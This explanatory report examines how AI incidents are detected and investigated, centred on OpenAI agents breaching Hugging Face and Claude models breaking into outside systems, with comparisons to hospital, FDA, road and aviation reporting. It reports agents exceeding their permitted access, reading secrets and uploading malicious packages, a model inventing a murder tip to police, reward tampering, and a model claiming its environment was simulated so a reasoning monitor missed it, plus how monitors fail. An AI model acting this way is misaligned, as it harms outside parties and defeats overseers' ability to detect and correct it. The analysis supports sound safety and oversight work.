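People argued about disclosure well before the reports came out. In late July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) covered calls for OpenAI to explain how the attack had happened. OpenAI replied that it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the company was still trying to understand the events. The misreading of "PHASEONE" somewhat supports OpenAI's caution, since an early account could easily have been wrong. But METR had pointed out that a narrow first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner.

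Before this investigation began, METR had proposed what a full investigation would require. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposals. The investigators received some of what METR had said would be required.

| What METR wanted | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| To run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol; OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the prototype |
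| Complete transcripts, or the means to recreate the events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| To search training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| To judge whether the planned fixes would work | Outside the agreed scope |

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on the seven questions. Six closely resemble questions that METR had already proposed, and OpenAI asked for the one about the benchmark. OpenAI chose to start the period under investigation on 26 June, because an agent first gained administrator access to the package repository that day, and to end it on 13 July, the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Those limits are reasonable for an account of the attack, but they exclude earlier warnings. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented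 the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's own report acknowledges that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May, and that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. These facts are central to the cause of the attack and to OpenAI's responsibility for it, but the outside investigators could not examine them.

OpenAI also had the right to redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 of these in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of the prototype's training and of the agents' budgets. The investigators state that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so. This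 assurance is valuable, but readers can't test it. A paraphrase is also weaker evidence of an agent's motives than the agent's own words.

OpenAI can reasonably claim that it was unusually open. It gave outside investigators unredacted transcripts while its own inquiry was still under way, made busy staff available, raised the token limit tenfold, and supplied more data when the investigators showed the first sets were inadequate. It did not pay the investigators. Wijk and colleagues call the arrangement an excellent precedent for independent investigations.

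The two reports of 26 August provide only limited confirmation of each other, because OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* drew on the outside investigation, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to verify it. OpenAI did have outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validate its key findings. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt the agents received and contains no code, whereas Hugging Face's technical account included code and evidence from its systems.

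The arrangement therefore worked best for reconstructing what had happened. By the third visit, outsiders could establish what the agents had done, how they had cooperated and what reasons they had written down. But the public depended mostly on OpenAI's own account of the behaviour's origins in training, the adequacy of the company's safeguards and the choice of remedy.

### Log features that save investigators' time

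These cases suggest several features that would make a log quicker to investigate. Controlled experiments support only the first. The others are inferred from the Hugging Face attack, where investigators had to do work because those features were missing.

| Feature | Evidence | Work it would save |
|---|---|---|
| A message wherever software detects an error, naming the file or setting involved | Yuan and colleagues; Shan and colleagues | Searching the code for the point of failure |
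| One identifier for each run, which also appears in the logs of every service the run uses | Wijk and colleagues | Matching actions and messages to their authors |
| An index of which runs used which tools, files and services | Wijk and colleagues | Guessing at keywords to find the relevant runs |
| The exact time of every action | Wijk and colleagues | Estimating the order of events |
| A count of all runs, with resets and missing stretches marked | Wijk and colleagues | Sampling to find out how much is missing |
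| A preserved copy of the model and its environment | Yuan and colleagues; Wijk and colleagues | Inferring from text what a re-run could test |

The shared identifier would probably have saved the most time. The package repository held the agents' messages but did not record which run had written each one, so an AI reader had to search millions of tokens. If each message had carried its run's identifier, the investigators could simply have looked it up. If the agents' requests to outside companies had carried an identifier too, OpenAI might have needed less than a week to learn that its agents were responsible. Some requests would still have lacked one, since agents that send traffic through somebody else's computer can leave the identifier out.

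Exact times take the least storage of any item on the list. A timestamp takes about eight bytes, so timestamps for a run with 10,000 actions would take about 80 kilobytes. Without them, the investigators spent part of two visits building and testing a substitute that was sometimes wrong by hours.

Preserving a model costs more, and it can conflict with safety. OpenAI had a good reason to lock away a prototype that had just broken into another company, but nobody could then put the prototype back in a similar situation, change one condition and see whether it behaved differently. A company could keep such a model in an isolated environment for investigators to use. The programmers who could reproduce the Apache crash hardly needed the log, but investigators often can't reproduce an AI agent's failure, so they depend much more on what the log contains.

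Most of these features are short labels that help an investigator find the right part of a long record and connect it to others. None of them adds much for people to read, whereas the usual response to a failure is to log more text.

Better logs would have shortened only part of the process. Four weeks passed between the agreement with OpenAI and publication, and the investigators were on site for six days. They spent much of the remaining time drafting, waiting for data, and going through rounds of feedback and redaction. After the second visit, for instance, OpenAI took five days to return its comments on the draft. Companies can reduce such delays by agreeing on redaction rules and response times before an incident.

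They can also arrange access in advance to a capable model whose safety filters won't block the evidence. Such filters stopped Hugging Face from using commercial models on its log, and they obstructed OpenAI's investigators until the company gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its cybersecurity filters. An outside investigator without the developer's help might have had to spend the first day looking for a usable model.

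## Whether monitoring catches errors in deployed systems

An investigation can't start until somebody notices the failure. OpenAI, for example, took nine days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A good monitor would have shortened that delay. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published a lot about their monitoring, but much of it is about what a monitor would have caught in incidents they already understood.

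### From signal to human review

A monitor collects signals from a running system. For an agent, these include its tool calls, network traffic, reasoning text and the load it puts on other services. The monitor uses fixed rules or another model to score how suspicious the run looks. If the score passes a threshold, the monitor alerts a person, who decides whether the problem is real and what to do.

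According to OpenAI's technical report, three alerts reached its staff around the time of the attack. On 27 June, a security tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open. On 5 July, an alert followed the outage of the package repository that the agents had overloaded. On 19 July, the security tool detected unusual requests involving identities and permissions. All three alerts concerned effects on OpenAI's infrastructure, and none showed what the agents were trying to achieve. The agents' reasoning text often revealed their goals, but OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of such text on coding agents used by its own staff rather than research runs.

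Monitors also differ in when they act. An offline monitor reads transcripts after the event, while a blocking monitor checks each action before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a blocking classifier that the company built after its own models broke into outside systems. The classifier looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking can prevent harm even if nobody reads the alert for an hour, but every false alarm interrupts legitimate work.

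A monitor also needs a standard for what counts as wrong, and that standard may have gaps. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out logins, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but not forms in general. A monitor that only compared actions with those instructions might have found nothing wrong.

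Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to state in every prompt which targets and actions are permitted, and to give the monitor the same information. This helps with boundaries that someone anticipated and wrote down. To catch the false tip, a monitor would probably have needed to check for something more general, such as whether the agent had told an outsider something it had no evidence for.

### The arithmetic of rare errors

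Suppose a company runs its agents 100,000 times a day and 0.1% of the runs, or 100, are bad. A monitor detects 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900, so it raises 90 true alerts and 999 false ones. Reviewing all 1,089 alerts at five minutes each takes about 91 hours a day, which is full-time work for 11 or 12 people.

If b is the share of runs that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

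share of alerts that are real = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The result here is about 8%. The company can change it by moving the threshold or building a better monitor, and these have very different effects. The rates below are invented.

| Monitor | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Bad runs missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
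| Original | 90% | 1% | 10 | 999 | 8% | 91 hours |
| Original, lower threshold | 95% | 3% | 5 | 2,997 | 3% | 258 hours |
| Original, higher threshold | 70% | 0.1% | 30 | 100 | 41% | 14 hours |
| Better monitor | 90% | 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 47% | 16 hours |

Lowering the threshold catches five more bad runs but adds 167 hours of review. Raising it cuts review to 14 hours but triples the number of bad runs missed. The better monitor needs 16 hours of review and still catches 90 bad runs, because it distinguishes them from sound ones more reliably. When errors are this rare, reducing false alarms saves far more time than any other improvement.

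A reviewer checking the original monitor's alerts would find about one bad run an hour, compared with one every 83 hours when reading runs at random. Both figures assume that the reviewer spends five minutes on each run and recognises every bad run they read. Five minutes is realistic only if the alert identifies the suspicious passage. If each alert took an hour to check, the original monitor would create 1,089 hours of work a day.

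A second monitor can screen the first one's alerts. If it passes on 95% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones, people receive about 135 alerts instead of 1,089 and need about 11 hours to review them. Four or five more runs would be missed, provided that the two monitors' mistakes are unrelated. Grouping related alerts also saves time. Reviewing a separate alert for each of the 700 or so agents in the Hugging Face attack would have taken 58 hours.

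Human reviewers can also wrongly dismiss errors that a monitor has caught. In April 2026, Anthropic paused changes to its model training environments to check them, and flagged more than 10% for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. In some cases, reviewers had dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. In the example above, if reviewers wrongly dismissed 20% of the true alerts, the company would act on only 72 of the 100 bad runs.

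### Searching 481 million transcripts

The worst failures can be rare. In the largest published search, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in July and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic had used an AI agent to pick out the runs that might have had internet access, and the agent missed some, including one with a fourth incident from January. Anthropic discovered that incident in August while assembling transcripts for METR.

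Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and reduced the total to 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. People spending five minutes on each transcript would have needed about 767,000 hours, or more than 380 working years.

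The four incidents involved seven runs, or roughly one in 69 million of the transcripts searched. At that rate, a monitor that wrongly flagged one sound run in a million would raise about 480 false alerts for seven real ones. Anthropic made the problem manageable by first looking for runs in which the model could reach the internet, a precondition for attacking an outside company through it. This shortcut works only for harms with a precondition that software can detect.

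The result is reassuring evidence that serious break-ins are rare, but finding four incidents that Anthropic already knew about is a weak test of the search. Even if those incidents had been a random sample of all such incidents, finding all four would be consistent with a detection rate as low as 47%. A search for break-ins can also miss lesser misconduct. Anthropic published these results on 9 September, a month before it reported the false tip and several other unintended actions.

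The first search failed because of its coverage, and coverage was a more general weakness. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring work had neglected evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The effect is easy to calculate:

share of errors caught = share of runs monitored × detection rate

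A monitor that detects 90% of errors in the runs it covers, but covers only 10% of runs, catches 9% of errors overall if the covered runs are typical. OpenAI's monitoring of model reasoning had a similar gap in coverage, and the company now aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools.

### From event to disclosure

The dates of recent incidents show where the time went.

| Incident (2026) | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the developer disclosed it |
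|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | 9 September |
| Earliest of three other Claude break-ins | April | Late July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet through the package repository | By 26 May | Around the same time | August |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | Alert on 19 July, linked to the attack on 20 July | 21 July |
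| Claude Haiku 4.5 submits a false murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | Police told on 7 October; public report on 9 October |

In four of the five cases, including the false tip to Philadelphia police, detection took longer than disclosure. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* confirms that Anthropic notified them on 7 October, 81 days after the event. But Anthropic was apparently unaware of the tip for 72 of those days and spent the other nine deciding what to do about it. The detection date is less certain than the other dates because it comes from The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's False Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026), a machine-written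 article that attributes it to the police statement.

Better detection would have made little difference in the May incident, because a team at OpenAI saw the activity at about the time it happened but did not escalate it.

Monitoring alerts played little part in finding the Claude break-ins. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress point out that Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. That disclosure prompted the review, which found three of the incidents, and preparations for an outside investigation uncovered the fourth.

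The affected organisations often noticed nothing either. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reported that two of the three victims had not detected the intrusions. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip from Anthropic. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that police records showed the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The spam filter saved detectives time, but nobody learned from it that an AI system was inventing evidence. Hugging Face did much better, locking the agents out two days after they got in.

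These delays probably understate the usual wait, because the table can include only incidents that somebody eventually found. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) likewise describes its examples as those identified to date. They fall into four groups: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a fee or access token, and using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool. Anthropic says they had minimal impact, but it has switched off live internet access for internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour.

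### Monitors tested on past incidents

OpenAI's strongest claim for monitoring is that the reasoning monitor it runs now would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. According to the report's timeline, an agent found the Hugging Face credentials at 09:41 UTC on 10 July, and Hugging Face's servers first disclosed internal data at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. If OpenAI dates the breach from that first disclosure, the monitor would have paged the team before any agent in the attack had those credentials.

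The claim is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI revised and expanded the monitor after the attack, when its staff already knew what to look for. It also gives no false alarm rate. That rate matters because a monitor that alerted the team every night would also have alerted it before the attack, but the team would soon have ignored it.

Paging staff is useful only if somebody then stops the work, and nobody did after the alert of 27 June. OpenAI has since made pausing the default. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds concerning activity, and it expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The false alarm rate matters more under this rule because each unresolved severe alert now stops an experiment.

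The events of 19 July show how much a one-hour limit on responding to alerts could matter. The security tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, gained full control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. A pause at 13:03 would have come before all of this. On 11 July, however, stolen production credentials appeared on the message board only 29 minutes after an agent uploaded the malicious file to Hugging Face. Even a one-hour limit would have been too slow at that stage, so the monitor's value depends on it giving a warning during the day or two of preparation.

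Anthropic replayed transcripts of its own incidents through several monitors and found that its new live blocking monitors reliably catch the kind of behaviour involved. The classifiers that stop cyberattacks in Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked all three main incidents, and the automatic check in Claude Code would have blocked two. A new offline monitor that reads reasoning caught the others but missed the most serious one, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package that 15 systems installed. The model kept writing that its environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true.

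That miss suggests combining monitors that use different signals. A monitor that checked only where the network traffic went would not have relied on the model's story. Anthropic also found that separate copies of Mythos 5, shown individual tool results without the earlier reasoning, were much more likely to recognise a real system. This supports Chen and colleagues' suggestion to withhold the agent's own account from the model that judges its work.

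The success of the cyberattack classifiers is less informative than it looks. Both companies had switched such classifiers off because the evaluations required the models to hack practice targets. OpenAI says its own classifiers would have flagged responses in the ExploitGym evaluation as unsafe, presumably including many from agents that were following instructions. A classifier that blocks all hacking would prevent these incidents, but it would also make the evaluation impossible to run. The evaluators needed a monitor that could distinguish permitted targets from forbidden ones.

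### Comparisons with a control

Counterfactual tests don't show how people would have responded to the alert, and before-and-after reports can't separate the effect of a new monitor from that of other safeguards introduced at the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic both expanded monitoring, but they also tightened isolation, restricted internet access and changed their training. If they report fewer incidents next year, monitoring may explain only part of the decrease.

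An Anthropic experiment bears on whether a monitor's findings are worth acting on. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that monitoring or quality reviews had identified as open to cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model did not misbehave to the same degree before this training, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

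The comparison supports the view that these flags identify a real cause of misconduct, and that a reviewer who dismisses a correct flag can do lasting harm. It is weaker evidence of how much the monitoring achieves in practice, because the experiment concentrated 80 bad environments in one model's training, whereas an ordinary run would mix a few undetected ones with many sound ones. It also didn't measure how many flawed environments the monitors miss.

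Anthropic's test of planted commands in Claude Code comes closest to directly comparing a monitor with people. The automatic check did far better than the human testers, but the commands were openly dangerous, and a false statement in an ordinary web form would be harder to catch.

### Monitoring AI in hospitals

Hospitals have used predictive software for longer than companies have used agents, and they can compare its predictions with what happened to patients. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

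The model raised alerts for 6,971 stays but identified only 843 of the sepsis cases, a detection rate of 33%. About 12% of its alerts were correct. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model, so staff had been receiving its alerts well before this study measured how many cases it missed. The example also shows that a high volume of alerts is not evidence that a monitor catches most cases.

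A model's behaviour can also change after a hospital installs it. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that daily alerts from the Epic model rose by 43% as the pandemic arrived, even though the number of inpatients fell by 35%. That is about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient. Staff can see such a change the same day, without waiting to learn who had sepsis. But they can't tell from the count alone whether the model has become less accurate or the remaining patients are sicker.

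A hospital has to wait for outcomes before it can measure a model's accuracy. If the model predicts death within 30 days, nobody can score today's predictions for a month. Monthly samples are often small as well. Suppose the model normally identifies 80% of the patients who die, and the hospital has 50 deaths a month. The margin of error on one month's detection rate is about 11 percentage points, so a fall to 70% could easily be chance. Pooling four months of data halves the margin, but the hospital then needs about five months to confirm the decline, including the wait for the last outcomes.

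Hospitals can watch for changes in the incoming data while they wait. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested this on chest X-rays in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. They concluded that tracking a model's performance was a poor way to detect changes in the images, such as those that came with COVID-19. The success of methods that examined the images directly depended heavily on the number of images and the kinds of patients. A change in the data is only a reason to look more closely, since the model may still perform well.

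Successful treatment can also make a model appear less accurate. If an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient who then recovers, the records may count the alert as false. A company that blocks an agent's actions has the same problem. Once the monitor has stopped a command, nobody observes the damage the command would have done, so a person has to judge from the attempt alone whether the alert was right.

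## Whether incident registries help find or prevent errors

Unlike a monitor, which covers one organisation's systems, an incident registry collects reports from many organisations, so one company can learn from another's failure. A reviewer who has read about the Replit deletion, for example, knows to check whether a coding agent can reach the production database. Catalini and colleagues argue that a past ruling may also make the next dispute cheaper to settle.

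Pooling reports can also expose faults too rare for any one company to recognise. If a fault appears once in 100,000 runs, a company that runs its agents 10,000 times a month will encounter it about once every ten months and will probably dismiss it as a one-off. Fifty such companies will together encounter it about five times a month, but they will see the pattern only if they notice the failures, report them, and describe them well enough for somebody to match them.

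### What the AI registries contain

The two best-known public registries are the AI Incident Database, maintained by the Responsible AI Collaborative, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains how they differ. The AI Incident Database accepts contributors' reports of any alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. The OECD's monitor draws on clusters of news articles about the same event, and it separates incidents from hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The two totals can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to how often AI fails.

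Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, built a third catalogue specifically for AI agents. They searched 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records, and merged duplicate reports, which left 487 records.

| Registry | How entries arrive | Details of how an agent failed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Contributors submit reports | Optional fields for autonomy and causes |
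| OECD monitor | A news platform supplies clusters of articles | Not among its core fields |
| Agent Incident Registry | Researchers search public sources and check each record | Required fields, with gaps marked as unknown |

None of the three includes how many times people used the system without trouble, and all three depend on what somebody chose to publish. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with the risks companies disclose to investors, warns that databases built on media coverage miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

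Better fields in a registry can't supply facts missing from its sources. For 390 of the 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry, the sources contain no information on how any safeguard performed. Kumar and colleagues could not establish the agent's level of access to its tools for any record. An engineer who wanted to know whether confirmation prompts prevent deletions could find relevant incidents in the registry, but not enough information to answer the question.

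Official report forms collect more information. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the European Commission's form covers the product's serial or batch number, its software version and the likely cause of the incident. The definitive cause goes in a later report. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), the OECD proposed a shared format with 29 criteria so that countries can compare reports. A shared format makes it easier to match similar failures, but somebody with access to the system's records still has to fill it in.

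The Agent Incident Registry has already helped researchers find gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests in which an attacker hides an instruction in material the agent reads. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. A company that relied on InjecAgent alone would never test for the kind of failure that deleted PocketOS's data. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, so it has an interest in finding such gaps, but anyone can check this one by looking at the InjecAgent tests, which all include an attacker.

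### What hospitals report

Hospitals have run incident reporting systems for much longer, and US inspectors have measured how much the systems miss. The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services first identified harm in a national sample of Medicare patients discharged in October 2008. It then asked the hospitals for their incident reports on those cases. Its 2012 report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, estimated that the systems had captured only 14% of the harmful events. Another 61% went unreported because staff did not think the harm was reportable, and the remaining 25% were of a kind that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time.

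The inspectors repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018 and published the results in 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Levy's *Tracking Adverse Events* (2012) and Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* describe what hospitals did with the events they captured.

| | 2012 report | 2025 report |
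|---|---|---|
| What counted as capturing an event | An incident report | An entry in any reporting or surveillance system |
| Share of harmful events captured | 14% | 35%, with another 16% unclear |
| Captured events that the hospital investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of 48 with enough information |
| Captured events that led to changes | 5 of 40 | 11 of 48 with enough information |

The later figure of 35% includes events that hospitals found by reviewing medical records, which flagged 54% of the captured events, and by monitoring patients in real time, which flagged 40%. These methods don't depend on somebody deciding to report, so the rise from 14% does not mean that staff became more willing to file reports.

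The chance that a harmful event leads to a change can be estimated as:

share of events that lead to a change = share captured × share of captured events that lead to a change

This gives about 2% for the first report (14% × 5/40) and 8% for the second (35% × 11/48), if the cases with enough information were typical. Some events need no change because nobody could have prevented them, but a hospital that relied on its reporting system would still have had no chance to learn from most of the harm it caused. Hospitals in the later study were also no more likely to capture serious harm than temporary harm.

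Staff often did not recognise the harm as harm. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* reports that they gave this reason for 46% of the missed events in the 2025 study, often because they saw the event as a known complication or side effect. For another 20%, they could not tell the harm from the patient's underlying illness. People who work with AI agents may behave similarly. A developer who finds an invented figure in an agent's report will probably correct it without reporting it, because agents are known to invent figures.

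Legal requirements did not ensure that hospitals reported harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside authority, but that hospitals reported five of the 15. The hospitals had already recorded these events, so failure to detect them does not explain the missing reports.

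If the fifty companies in the earlier example reported only 14% of their failures, their registry would receive about one report of the fault every six weeks instead of five a month. Capture rates for AI could be higher or lower than for hospitals. An AI company could measure its own rate the way the inspectors did, by having people check a random sample of agent runs and seeing what share of the errors they find are already in its incident records.

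### Medical AI in the FDA's database

Makers of medical devices in the US must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined the reports on 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023. They found only 943 reports, and 594 of those were about two products: a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor.

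The reports on AI devices often lacked basic facts, and had more gaps than reports on medical devices in general. None gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date. 73% did not show whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on medical devices in general.

The categories could also mislead anyone who didn't read the narratives. Two events were classified as deaths, but in both cases the reporter had described the death as unrelated to the device. Another report recorded an injury after heart-analysis software appeared to miss a patient's disease, but the manufacturer's investigation found that a human analyst had made the mistake.

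Narratives can also reveal dangers that are not apparent from the number of reports. One system for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, both classified as malfunctions, and neither patient suffered severe harm. Both times, the system had failed to send emergency alerts to the intended staff. A manager who ranked devices by number of reports would put this one near the bottom, even though a hospital using it would want to know about the failure immediately.

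Some faults in AI systems can't be seen in any single case. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 of them have it. No individual prediction is clearly wrong, because a patient with an 80% chance may still be healthy. The fault is visible only across the group, but the FDA's system collects reports one event at a time. If a coding agent slightly overstated how thoroughly it had tested its work, that fault would also be visible only across many cases.

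Missing version numbers are also a problem because developers keep changing their software. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received software updates. If a report doesn't identify the version, a hospital can't tell whether the fault is still present in the software it runs.

The FDA's records become more useful when researchers combine them with other data. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* followed 903 devices and found that those without public information about supporting clinical studies had a higher risk of recall. A hospital could use this finding to decide which devices to examine first. It is a correlation, so it does not show that publishing a study would make a device safer.

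### Why counts need a number of uses

The number of reports about a product depends on three things:

reports = number of uses × share of uses that go wrong × share of failures reported

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh et al., 2015) analysed 14 years of FDA reports and treated them as a lower bound on how often patients came to harm. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* summarises its rates for different specialties. The example below uses these real rates with invented numbers of procedures.

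| | Gynaecology and urology | Heart, chest, head and neck surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Reported adverse events per 100,000 procedures | 106.3 | 232.9 |
| Number of reports | 213 | 47 |

Gynaecology and urology have less than half the rate per procedure of the other specialties, but more than four times as many reports. Someone who saw only the last row would conclude that robots cause the most trouble in those two specialties.

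Even when the number of procedures is known, differences in reporting rates can distort the comparison. If surgeons reported 25% of adverse events in gynaecology and urology and 60% in the other specialties, the true rates would be 425 and 388 per 100,000 respectively, and the order would reverse again. To compare the risks, a researcher needs the number of uses and an estimate of the share of events reported, like the one the hospital inspectors produced.

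AI registries have neither. *Whose Risks Count?* notes that OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any of the listed companies in its sample except Alphabet, Google's parent. That could mean OpenAI's products fail more often, or that more people use them and more journalists write about them. The Agent Incident Registry has 336 cases in which a generative AI agent acted, and 24% of them involved real harm. Leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raises that share to 40%. Kumar and colleagues say their counts can't be used to estimate how often agents fail or to rank vendors.

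Counts are still useful for some purposes. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* argues that a database's count is probably a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm, even if it includes some incidents twice, because people under-report AI harms. One well-described case is enough for a reviewer who wants to know what can go wrong.

### Crash reports and the Waymo recall

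Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. These reports have led directly to at least one defect inquiry. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas after it identified four reports of crashes in poor visibility, such as fog or sun glare, with the Full Self-Driving system engaged. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The four reports were enough to reveal a shared condition that engineers could investigate, though far too few to calculate a crash rate.

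Outsiders learn less from the same reports, because companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the description of the crash and the software version as confidential business information. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) report that an investigation found three more fatal crashes in the filings, but that redactions limit what the public can learn about them. The reporting order also doesn't require companies to state how far their vehicles drove. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes its mileage voluntarily, so researchers can calculate its crash rates.

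A registry can also help a regulator check whether a remedy worked. Waymo's taxis had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses with flashing lights or an extended stop arm. Waymo finished installing new software on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall that December. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 to determine whether the recall had solved the problem. NHTSA stated that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix.

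That is good evidence that the software did not eliminate the fault, but not that it failed to reduce it. The fix was almost a year old by then, so there had been plenty of time for new incidents. For instance, if there were 20 incidents in the three months before a fix and 30 in the eleven months after it, 60% would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate fell from 6.7 to 2.7. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the public filing hides the total and that the inquiry is not a finding against Waymo. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

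According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its robotaxis*, NHTSA's first inquiry followed a video from Atlanta of a Waymo taxi driving around a school bus. Waymo reported no collisions, so crash reports could not have prompted the inquiry. A system that collects only crashes omits near misses like this, in which the vehicle did something dangerous but nobody happened to be in the way.

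### Near misses in aviation

Aviation's confidential reporting system exists largely because news of a near miss at one airline did not reach the others. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

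The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the collection of reports. NASA's staff remove identifying details, look for hazards and send out alerts. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes.

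Protecting people who report errors seems to have greatly increased reporting in Denmark. Danish air traffic controllers faced punishment for errors they reported until a 2001 law gave them confidentiality and protection from penalties. Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. Controllers can't have become that much more careless in a year, so most of the rise must come from events that would previously have gone unreported.

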